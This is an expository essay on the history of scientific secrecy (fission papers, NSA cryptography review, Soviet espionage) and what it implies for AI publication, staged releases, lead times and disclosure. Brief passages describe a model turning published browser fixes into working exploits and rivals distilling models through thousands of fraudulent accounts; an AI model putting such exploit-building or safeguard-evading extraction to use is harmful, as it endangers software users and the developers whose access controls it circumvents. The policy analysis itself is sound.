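In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that reactors would produce plutonium, which nobody had yet made, and that plutonium could undergo fission. Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. On 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process. They hadn't noticed the connection to fission, so they had seen no reason to hold the letter back.

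Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had by then persuaded the National Research Council, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, to set up a committee on publications. He wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send papers on fission to his group before printing them. The group released harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, a year and a half before the United States entered the war. Glenn Seaborg's team, which discovered plutonium that winter, submitted its findings to the *Physical Review*, but the details were not published until after the war, according to the review magazine Inference.

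Many of the same people took part in both attempts, and the comparison suggests what a pact needs.

| What a pact needs | Spring 1939 | Summer 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Few groups that must agree | Laboratories in four countries | Laboratories and journals in one country |
| A sponsor whom researchers trust | Refugee physicists, acting privately | A committee of the National Research Council |
| Credit for withheld work | Proof of the submission date | Proof of the date, later publication and public thanks |
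| Agreement on the danger | Fermi, Bohr and the French doubted that a bomb was near | France was falling, and leading physicists felt almost at war |

The last row probably mattered most. The promise of credit was much the same in both years, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of Berkeley's radiation laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. If scientists agree to hold back papers only once alarm is general, some of the important papers are likely to be out already, as they were in this case.

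Katja Grace examined Szilard's efforts in a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that wanted to know whether they held lessons for AI. MIRI's *New report* summarises her conclusions. Szilard made several correct and important predictions, but his patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. His campaign kept many sensitive results out of print. It probably slowed the German project on average, but this may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

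The summary also says that the campaign largely ended with Joliot-Curie's refusal. That is hard to reconcile with Weart's account, in which the papers on carbon and plutonium were withheld a year later. Wellerstein thinks the campaign was Szilard's most important contribution, because it got physicists used to reviewing papers for security. Their system developed in stages into the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project. The people who set it up expected it to be temporary.

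### The National Security Agency and cryptography

The next such dispute concerned cryptographic mathematics that anyone with a computer could use. With older ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange messages. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key even while an eavesdropper listened. British government cryptographers had found the same idea earlier and kept it secret.

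A reader needed little to use Diffie-Hellman key exchange, as a small example shows. Two people openly choose the numbers 23 and 5. One picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder when 5^6 is divided by 23, which is 8. The other picks 15 and sends the remainder for 5^15, which is 19. The first person then works out the remainder for 19^6, and the second works out the remainder for 8^15. Both get 2, their shared key. With numbers hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who saw everything they sent had no practical way to find the key.

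The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, considered the technique classified, even though it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had seen no secret material. In July 1977, J. A. Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that publishing such work might break arms export laws. Meyer worked for the NSA, but a Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own.

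Hellman and two of his students were due to speak at one of the institute's conferences that October. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) recounts that a university lawyer thought the talks were legal and promised that Stanford would defend Hellman if the government prosecuted, but added, "we can't go to jail for you". Hellman gave the students' talks while they stood beside him on stage, and the government took no action.

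Other researchers received formal secrecy orders. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the case of George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. The Patent Office ordered him not to disclose how the device worked and threatened him with two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he did. It withdrew the order in June 1978, after protests.

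The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, first sought a law restricting cryptographic research but found no support in Congress or the White House. Hellman told him that such a law wouldn't work, because angry researchers would "give 100 talks" before submitting a paper. Inman then turned to voluntary review. A study group of academics and university administrators, together with the NSA's general counsel, recommended that authors send manuscripts to the agency and to a journal at the same time. The NSA would explain any objection as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser, and could ignore the panel's decision. Davida, the only dissenter in the group, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

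By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and had settled both cases with the authors. In 1989 it said it approved about 93% of submissions. By then the system was easy to evade. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports on a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood on the stage in 1977, who now worked at Xerox. Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish the paper, while the NSA said it had no record of reviewing it. One of the people Merkle had asked for comments gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites around the world.

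Accounts differ on how long the review lasted. Inman recalled that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) described it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term harm to research. Both could be true if the procedure formally remained in place while more and more researchers ignored it.

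Either way, it is hard to show that the review protected any important secret. The most important ideas had come out before it began. The NSA had even seen an earlier grant proposal from Ronald Rivest, who used the money to help develop RSA, the system that came to secure most encrypted internet traffic. According to *Keeping Secrets*, an internal NSA history criticises the proposal as too vague for the agency to recognise the threat. McMillan and Abelson's letter had also got through because nobody checking it understood what it would lead to.

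The agency had more success influencing products than holding back papers. It tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key in a new national encryption standard from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Removing one bit halves the number of possible keys, so removing eight made a search through all of them 256 times easier.

Inman later said that foreign governments and companies had adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had feared. He also said that if he were deciding again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect American companies.

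### Is AI more like cryptography than physics?

Brundage, Avin and colleagues argue in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AI shares several features with cryptography. Both consist of algorithms, which have no physical form, and run on general-purpose computers. Both have many legitimate uses and can protect people as well as harm them. Governments might therefore try to apply the controls they once used on cryptography to AI. Brundage and colleagues advise them not to, or to do so only very cautiously.

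The similarity makes secrecy look difficult. A reader of Turner's plutonium paper would still have needed a reactor and a chemical plant to use it. Public-key cryptography required only a computer, and Gilmore's 8,000 copies cost almost nothing to send.

AI falls somewhere between physics and cryptography, since a model's weights are as easy to copy as a cipher but a training method is of little use without chips and data. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can publish anything from a vague description to working code with a trained model and instructions. The less they share, the more skill and computing power an outsider needs to reproduce the result.

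The review of cryptography papers would also be hard to copy in AI. Wallerstein thought it depended on unusual conditions, since the field had only a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. One agency understood the work well enough to judge it and rarely found a problem. AI has far more researchers and papers, and no agency understands the whole field as well.

### The staged release of GPT-2

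In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. It published the weights of four progressively larger versions that year, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

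OpenAI used the nine months to look for misuse and to give four outside research groups early access. Its own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), reports that it found people discussing misuse online but almost nobody acting on it. Those people mostly showed little technical understanding, and they lost interest within a few months. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, which suggests that a company can attract interest in misusing its model by declaring it too dangerous to release.

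This is weak evidence that release was safe, because OpenAI was watching public forums and could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. It knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The result is also a poor guide to later models, which can do far more than write paragraphs.

The delay also didn't stop others from reproducing GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own version and planned to publish it, but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show how easy it was to reproduce the model. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that after releasing the smaller models they could no longer rely on secrecy, because a determined group could build the largest one itself.

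Later developers had trouble even keeping to a release schedule. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's own computers and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

Staged release gives outsiders time to test a model, but the company usually chooses the testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that auditors may fear losing early access if they report unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose the testers instead, which would give AI a trusted sponsor like the one physicists found in 1940.

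### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Researchers on both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed their arguments from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the maker before the public. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether this custom suits AI. They answered that it depends on how much a publication adds to what attackers and defenders would have known or could have done without it.

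A paper makes little difference to attackers who could have discovered the result themselves, or to those who can't understand or use it. It most helps those in between, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. Suppose 1,000 groups want to misuse a new method. If 10 could discover it alone and 900 couldn't apply a paper about it, publishing the paper helps the other 90. If releasing the trained model's weights cuts the number who can't use the method from 900 to 300, the release helps up to 690. A developer might therefore publish a paper but withhold the weights.

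Defenders benefit if they didn't already know about the problem and can do something about it. Shevlane and Dafoe compare several fields on this point:

- Software. Programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user over the internet, so disclosure often helps defenders.
- Master keys. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys in that building. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible.
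- Viruses. Publishing a way to make a dangerous virus does little for defence if nobody can produce a vaccine.
- Nuclear weapons. A centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium but does not help its neighbour build a better shelter.

Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, which are hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. A program might detect fake voices, but it might have to listen to everyone's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out other benefits, such as faster science and economic growth, which could outweigh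 the harm.

Shevlane and Dafoe also advise researchers to disregard the possibility that someone else will soon publish the same result, and to ask instead which rule they would want the whole field to follow. Fermi and the French team both reasoned that others would publish anyway, and each group's decision to publish made the other's look sensible. But the advice is hard to follow alone, because a researcher who holds back when a rival is about to publish gives up the credit and may prevent nothing. Szilard wanted a pact for this reason.

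Two recent decisions fit the framework fairly well. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weights model for more safety tests, saying it could not take the weights back once they were out. It released the model in August. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could repair their programs first. A head start should help more here than with faked voices, because programmers can fix software, but it lasts only until another developer has a similar model.

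### Openness and racing

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a separate worry, that open publication could make developers careless by narrowing the gaps between them. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas.

Bostrom expected openness to do good in the short term, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. The long-term effect was less clear. Companies that can't keep their discoveries to themselves may spend less on research, but they also waste less effort repeating each other's work. Companies also had selfish reasons to publish. Talented researchers prefer employers who let them build a reputation, and a firm may give away software in order to sell related services.

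Bostrom's main concern was the period just before very advanced AI. A developer with a one-year lead over its nearest rival could spend several months on safety tests and still finish first. If publishing everything had cut that lead to two weeks, the developer would lose the race by running the same tests, so it might skip them. Openness could also stop a small group from monopolising the technology, and Bostrom did not claim to know which effect would be larger. He favoured openness about safety methods and an organisation's goals, since outsiders could then contribute to the safety work and supervise the plans.

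### The case for publishing

Bohr objected to secrecy in 1939 because he thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to hide important results from military experts when so much was already public. In an open letter to the United Nations in 1950, he argued more broadly that nations would trust each other only if they shared knowledge freely.

Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, gave President Truman similar advice in a letter in September 1945, part of which is reproduced in Grace's interview with Wellerstein. Bush argued that the secret of the bomb lay mainly in its construction and manufacture rather than the science. He expected Russia to learn a good deal of American science by spying, while the United States would gain little in return. He also argued that Americans couldn't keep scientific secrets from Russia without keeping them from most of their own scientists.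 Bush's distinction between science and manufacture is useful for AI, but it offers less protection there, because a thief can copy a model's weights far more easily than a uranium plant.

Secrecy also removes outside checks. German physicists had stopped publishing by the time they made their mistake about graphite, so no foreign reader could correct it. Ord likewise complained that secrecy kept outsiders from checking the calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences review concluded that "security through secrecy" would slow American science enough to weaken the country's security.

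People who decide what to withhold often have something to gain. A company that keeps a training method secret for safety reasons also keeps it from competitors, and outsiders can rarely tell which reason mattered more. Self-interest can favour publication too. Joliot-Curie's team wanted funding. Hellman later admitted that in his fight with the NSA he had listened to his ego instead of working out what was right, though he said he would still have done most of what he did.

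Breit's committee offers a partial answer to this problem, because authors did not make the final decision about their own papers. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to publish. A company that wanted to show its caution was sincere could let independent researchers examine what it had withheld, including any evidence that the danger was smaller than it had said.

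## How long technical secrets last

A company or government that withholds a result keeps its advantage only until someone else has the same result. Spies may steal it, and employees may take it to a new job. Another group may rediscover it independently. Rivals who know only that something is possible may spend enough to work out the rest.

### What Soviet spies passed on

In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, which was then two months old. American scientists saw the British findings no sooner, because the head of the US uranium committee had filed the report away. Ord lists the main secrets that reached the Soviet Union:

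| Date | What the Soviets learned |
|---|---|
| September 1941 | Summary of the MAUD report |
| Early 1942 | The United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb |
| March 1943 | Reactors could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium for a bomb |
| February 1945 | The United States and Britain were buying up the world's uranium |
| March 1945 | Implosion might be a useful technique |
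| September 1945 | Details of the explosive lenses, and of the device that supplies the first neutrons |
| October 1945 | A very detailed description of the implosion bomb |

The Soviets may have learned of implosion earlier than this, since Ord writes elsewhere that Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist at Los Alamos, described the implosion bomb to them in October 1944.

According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees were spies, but they passed about 10,000 pages to the Soviet Union. Most of the spies believed in communism, and Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than money. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was particularly worried that Congress would discover its budget, and that worry may have drawn attention away from Soviet spying.

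The usual estimate is that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes favours two, mainly because Soviet physicists learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. David Holloway, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, thinks that without stolen information it could have produced a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did.

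Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked everything so laboriously. They had reason to, since the programme's leaders thought Stalin might have them shot if the first test failed. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, which seems right. Gordin does accept that the spies removed a lot of uncertainty. Two separate spies supplied the implosion design, so the Soviets could be fairly confident it wasn't an American trick.

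### The Smyth Report and the missing names

Within a week of the Hiroshima bombing, the US government published an official account of the Manhattan Project, the Smyth Report. Groves had commissioned it because thousands of scientists would soon go home and talk. They could use the report to tell what they were free to discuss and what they could go to prison for revealing. It covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production, but not implosion.

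Ord thinks the report was of little use to the Soviets, who already knew most of it from spies. Gordin thinks it helped them a good deal, as a checklist of problems to solve and as a primer for the thousands of engineers who joined the programme. Both can be true, because a government can hand a published book to all its engineers but will show stolen documents to very few.

The first edition of the report had a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The second edition left it out. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and realised from the deletion that the problem was important.

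AI has made this kind of comparison cheap for software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to build working attacks on six unrepaired releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

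*Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) recounts that physicists in Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan noticed their American colleagues' names disappearing from journals and guessed that the United States had a large fission project. Ord doubts that the Americans could have avoided this.

The most valuable secret may have been that an atomic bomb was feasible. Before Hiroshima, a government that paid for a bomb programme risked losing all the money if it spent too little or the idea didn't work. Hiroshima made that risk much smaller. Stalin approved a modest programme in 1942 and greatly expanded it as soon as the Americans used the bomb.

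### Knowing how and being able to build

Ord compares the dates at which five countries acquired three nuclear technologies:

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 | 1985 | 1971 |

Some of these dates are debatable. The Soviet bomb of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the first true Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955. Britain bought its missiles from the United States. The missile dates seem to be for weapons in service, since the Soviet Union had test-flown one in 1957.

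The gaps in the table are lead times, and they are much longer than the secrets lasted. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos and knew a great deal about the bomb in 1945, but it still took seven years to test its own. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb eight years after Cairncross sent the MAUD summary. Both countries had to build reactors and chemical plants, and the Soviets were also fighting a war for part of that time.

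Ord estimates that key ideas took roughly two months to two years to leak from the American and British projects. The leak of the MAUD summary fits the lower figure. The upper figure looks a little short, because by Ord's own dates the Americans worked out in May 1940 that plutonium should explode, and the Soviets learned this almost three years later.

Ord concludes that AI developers can't put off safety research until they have built a powerful system, because even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, rivals would be close behind and leave them almost no time for it. The advice seems sound, but the argument assumes that a rival who has the idea can soon build the system. Going from the idea to a working bomb took years, and how long the same step takes in AI depends on whether the rival already has enough chips and skilled staff.

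### Staff who leave

Groves could keep scientists at Los Alamos during the war, but not afterwards. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had given the Soviets their fullest account of implosion, went back to Britain in 1946 to work on the British programme. In the 1950s the United States tried to protect its secrets by deporting Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, on unproven suspicions of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

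AI companies have less control over their staff than Groves did. Many are in California, where most agreements not to join a competitor are unenforceable. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and several of them had helped build GPT-3. Employees who change jobs may not take documents, but they still remember which experiments failed. It is hard to measure how much knowledge moves this way, because neither the employee nor the new employer has any reason to report it.

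### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Public-key cryptography is an unusually clear case of independent rediscovery. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, found the main ideas in the early 1970s and kept them secret. American researchers then found and published the same ideas without knowing about the British work.

| Result | Found at GCHQ | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can exchange secret messages without first sharing a key | James Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Nearly 7 years |
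| The method now called RSA | Clifford Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, August 1977 | Just under 4 years |
| Diffie-Hellman key exchange | Malcolm Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Nearly 3 years |

Ellis had shown that such a system was possible in principle, but had no practical way to build one. His colleagues knew of his result for more than three years and didn't find one either. Cocks, who had just joined the agency, solved the problem within a day of hearing about it, so knowing that something is possible can be of little use until the right person learns of it.

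GCHQ didn't reveal its work on public-key cryptography until December 1997. It had kept secret for almost 28 years that it was first, but the methods had been public for twenty of those years.

### A simple model of lead time

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how leaks and rediscovery combine. Suppose a developer has one rival. The rival may get the secret through a leak, at a constant rate L per month, or by rediscovery, at a constant rate R. If the two are independent, the chance that the secret lasts t months is e^(−(L + R)t), and

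expected lead time = 1/(L + R)

If leaks alone would end the secret after 18 months on average and rediscovery alone would end it after 12, then L is 1/18 per month and R is 1/12 per month. The expected lead time is 1/(1/18 + 1/12), or 7.2 months. The secret has a 19% chance of lasting a year.

Perfect security would remove L and raise the expected lead time by 4.8 months, to 12. If there were three rivals, each rediscovering the secret at the same rate, and the overall leak rate stayed the same, the first of them would get it after 3.3 months on average. Perfect security would then add only about three weeks. Even perfect security therefore protects a lead for much less time when there are many rivals.

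The model fails in several ways that matter:

- The rates change. Only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau are known to have thought of a neutron chain reaction in the five years before the discovery of fission. Once news of fission spread, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer all thought of it within about a week.
- Leaks cause rediscoveries, as the spies' reports on reactors did with the Soviet lattice design.
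- A product usually depends on more than one secret. If a rival needs ten independent secrets and each lasts 7.2 months on average, the rival has to wait about 21 months for the last of them.
- People overlook information they could have used. The Soviets paid no attention to McMillan and Abelson's published letter on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, until their spies brought up plutonium three years later.
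- The rival still has to build the thing.

### How far behind the leaders are in AI

The best evidence on lead times in AI comes from open-weight models, since anyone can download and test them. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. It averaged four months between January and May 2026, or six if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. From January 2023 to October 2025, the lag averaged three months.

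The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model released in June 2026, did as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole computer networks, it was nearly seven months behind. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The US standards agency NIST found the same model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

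| Who measured it | What they measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Combined benchmarks, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| NIST | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
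| Epoch AI | Hacking ability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The true lag is probably longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months when the questions are public, but 8 to 10 months when they are private. Epoch suspects that developers of open models work harder at raising their scores on public tests. The leading companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, which comparisons therefore cannot include.

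An average can also hide a large gap in one ability. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

These figures put an upper limit on how long a closed developer can expect to be the only one with a given ability, and for most abilities that limit is now under a year. They don't measure how long a secret lasts, because they include the time a rival needs to train a model and depend partly on rivals choosing to release their weights.

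A leak of weights can cut a developer's lead to days. In February 2023 Meta announced its Llama model and offered the weights only to researchers and officials it approved. According to Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), the weights were public a week later.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. It was the first well-known reasoning model, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI showed users only summaries of this reasoning and did not publish the training method. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a description of its training. Epoch judged that R1 rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost.

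OpenAI had kept the method secret, but showing that it existed probably helped DeepSeek, much as Hiroshima helped the Soviet programme. The method also turned out to be fairly simple. DeepSeek gave the model problems with answers that a computer could check, and rewarded it for getting them right.

R1 was close to the best case for an imitator. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time R1 was released. OpenAI announced a stronger reasoning model, o3, in December 2024. A year later, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 146.5 on Epoch's index, against 147.3 for o3. That difference is well within the margin of error, so DeepSeek took about a year to catch up this time.

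### Copying a model by asking it questions

When a company sells access to a model, rivals can also learn from the model's outputs. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do the same by sending the model millions of questions and training on the answers, without seeing the weights or the training method.

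Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports a later accusation that operators linked to Alibaba held 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That averages 640,000 a day, or only about 25 for each of the more than 25,000 accounts used, which is no more than a busy programmer might send. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September.

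In a joint advisory that month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, naming six Chinese companies and calling distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies advised American developers to watch for suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers those accounts receive.

Part of the agencies' evidence doesn't fit their timeline. They list a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Both came out after that period and long after the original R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but the list can't show how it caught up with o1 in four months.

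Distillation doesn't copy everything, either. The agencies believe that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a leading Anthropic model. K3 was still far behind the American models at hacking, possibly because American companies restrict what their models will do in that area, so rivals can't collect those answers to train on.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is hard to steal because people learn it by practice and can't fully write it down. Knowing how to tell that a training run is going wrong is one example. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives another, research taste, which is the ability to pick problems that will turn out to matter. The AI researcher Rohin Shah reported that advanced doctoral students at Berkeley had much better taste than beginners, and that professors had better taste still. It isn't clear whether researchers at the best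 company have a similar advantage over those at the second-best.

Tacit knowledge has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that countries with information about weapon designs often still can't build a weapon.

Tacit knowledge protects an AI developer less well, because a finished model contains the results of its makers' skill. Someone who steals or downloads the weights can use the model without understanding how it was made, and would need that understanding only to build a better one.

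### Computing power and uranium

By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, and they hoped this would keep other countries from building a bomb even if the design leaked. The Soviet Union was short of uranium, and German stocks it captured in 1945 brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

Spying weakened the uranium policy. With poor ore, separating enough uranium-235 for a gun-type bomb would have been slow and expensive. Making plutonium was more practical, but a plutonium bomb had to use implosion, and the spies had supplied that design. The policy could not have worked in the long run anyway, because low-grade uranium ore is too common for anyone to control.

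Sastry and colleagues see advanced chips as a similar point of control for AI. Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them and block their sale, and only a few companies can make them. A large cluster of them also needs a big building and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that spying should matter less if progress depends mostly on computing power than if it depends on a few clever ideas.

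Sastry and colleagues describe the limits of this comparison. Chips aren't radioactive, so customs officers can't detect them as they can uranium. More importantly, as Hatz also noted, people can get around the control by using released weights. A country that stole a bomb design still had to find the uranium, but a person with moderate skill can download the weights and skip training, which is the most expensive step and takes far more computing power than running the model.

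Developers also keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, eleven times as many, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as high on Epoch's index, 148.2 against 150.0. Moonshot may have managed this through better methods, distillation or both.

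A shortage of chips should hurt more at the frontier, where nobody has yet shown how to do something with little computing power and there is no stronger model to copy. Sastry and colleagues expect controls on computing power mainly to delay others from getting an ability, rather than prevent it. AISI likewise treats the lag in hacking ability as the time defenders have to repair their systems before anyone can download a model capable of attacking them.

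## How much AI developers now disclose

Rivals can catch up with a developer by reading what it publishes, as well as by using spies or fraudulent accounts. In 2020 Levin and Maas granted that AI had an open culture that the wartime bomb project lacked, and that fairly described the previous decade. Big technology companies hired academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. Universities then built on the companies' results. Google and Microsoft led the industry in publications and citations between 2010 and 2023, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023). Google published the transformer in 2017, and its competitors used the design for their own language models.

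### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion weights in 96 layers), the amount of text it learned from (300 billion tokens) and the mixture of sources, including 60% from a filtered crawl of the web and 3% from Wikipedia. Outsiders could work out a good deal from this. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so GPT-3 needed about

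6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 operations

Anyone who knew the speed and price of the chips could turn that into a rough budget.

In March 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 with a technical report of about 100 pages, much of it on safety tests. The company withheld the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, and that the company had been wrong to share its earlier research so openly.

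The GPT-4 Technical Report did show that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. But the graph gave computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so readers could see that the scaling law had worked without being able to use it.

Other companies became more secretive too. Semafor reports that after ChatGPT, the top AI firms began asking employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. Open-weight models also take about six months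 to catch up with closed ones, so a paper published after the delay will still help a university, but a serious rival may learn little new from it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Accounts from staff show that policies changed, but not by how much. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a scorecard for AI companies, provides the most detailed measurement. (A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many uses.) The index lists 100 pieces of information that a company could make public about its leading model, and companies get a point for each one they disclose in enough detail. Of the 100, 34 concern what goes into a model, including 20 on data and 9 on computing power. The rest cover the model itself, how the company releases it, and how people use it.

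The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Part of the change comes from differences in method. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to write their own reports, and each company revealed new facts on an average of 16.6 of the 100 points. In 2025 the researchers changed many of the indicators and had to look up the information themselves for six of the 13 companies.

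Four of the 13 companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were new to the index, and all four scored in the bottom half. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

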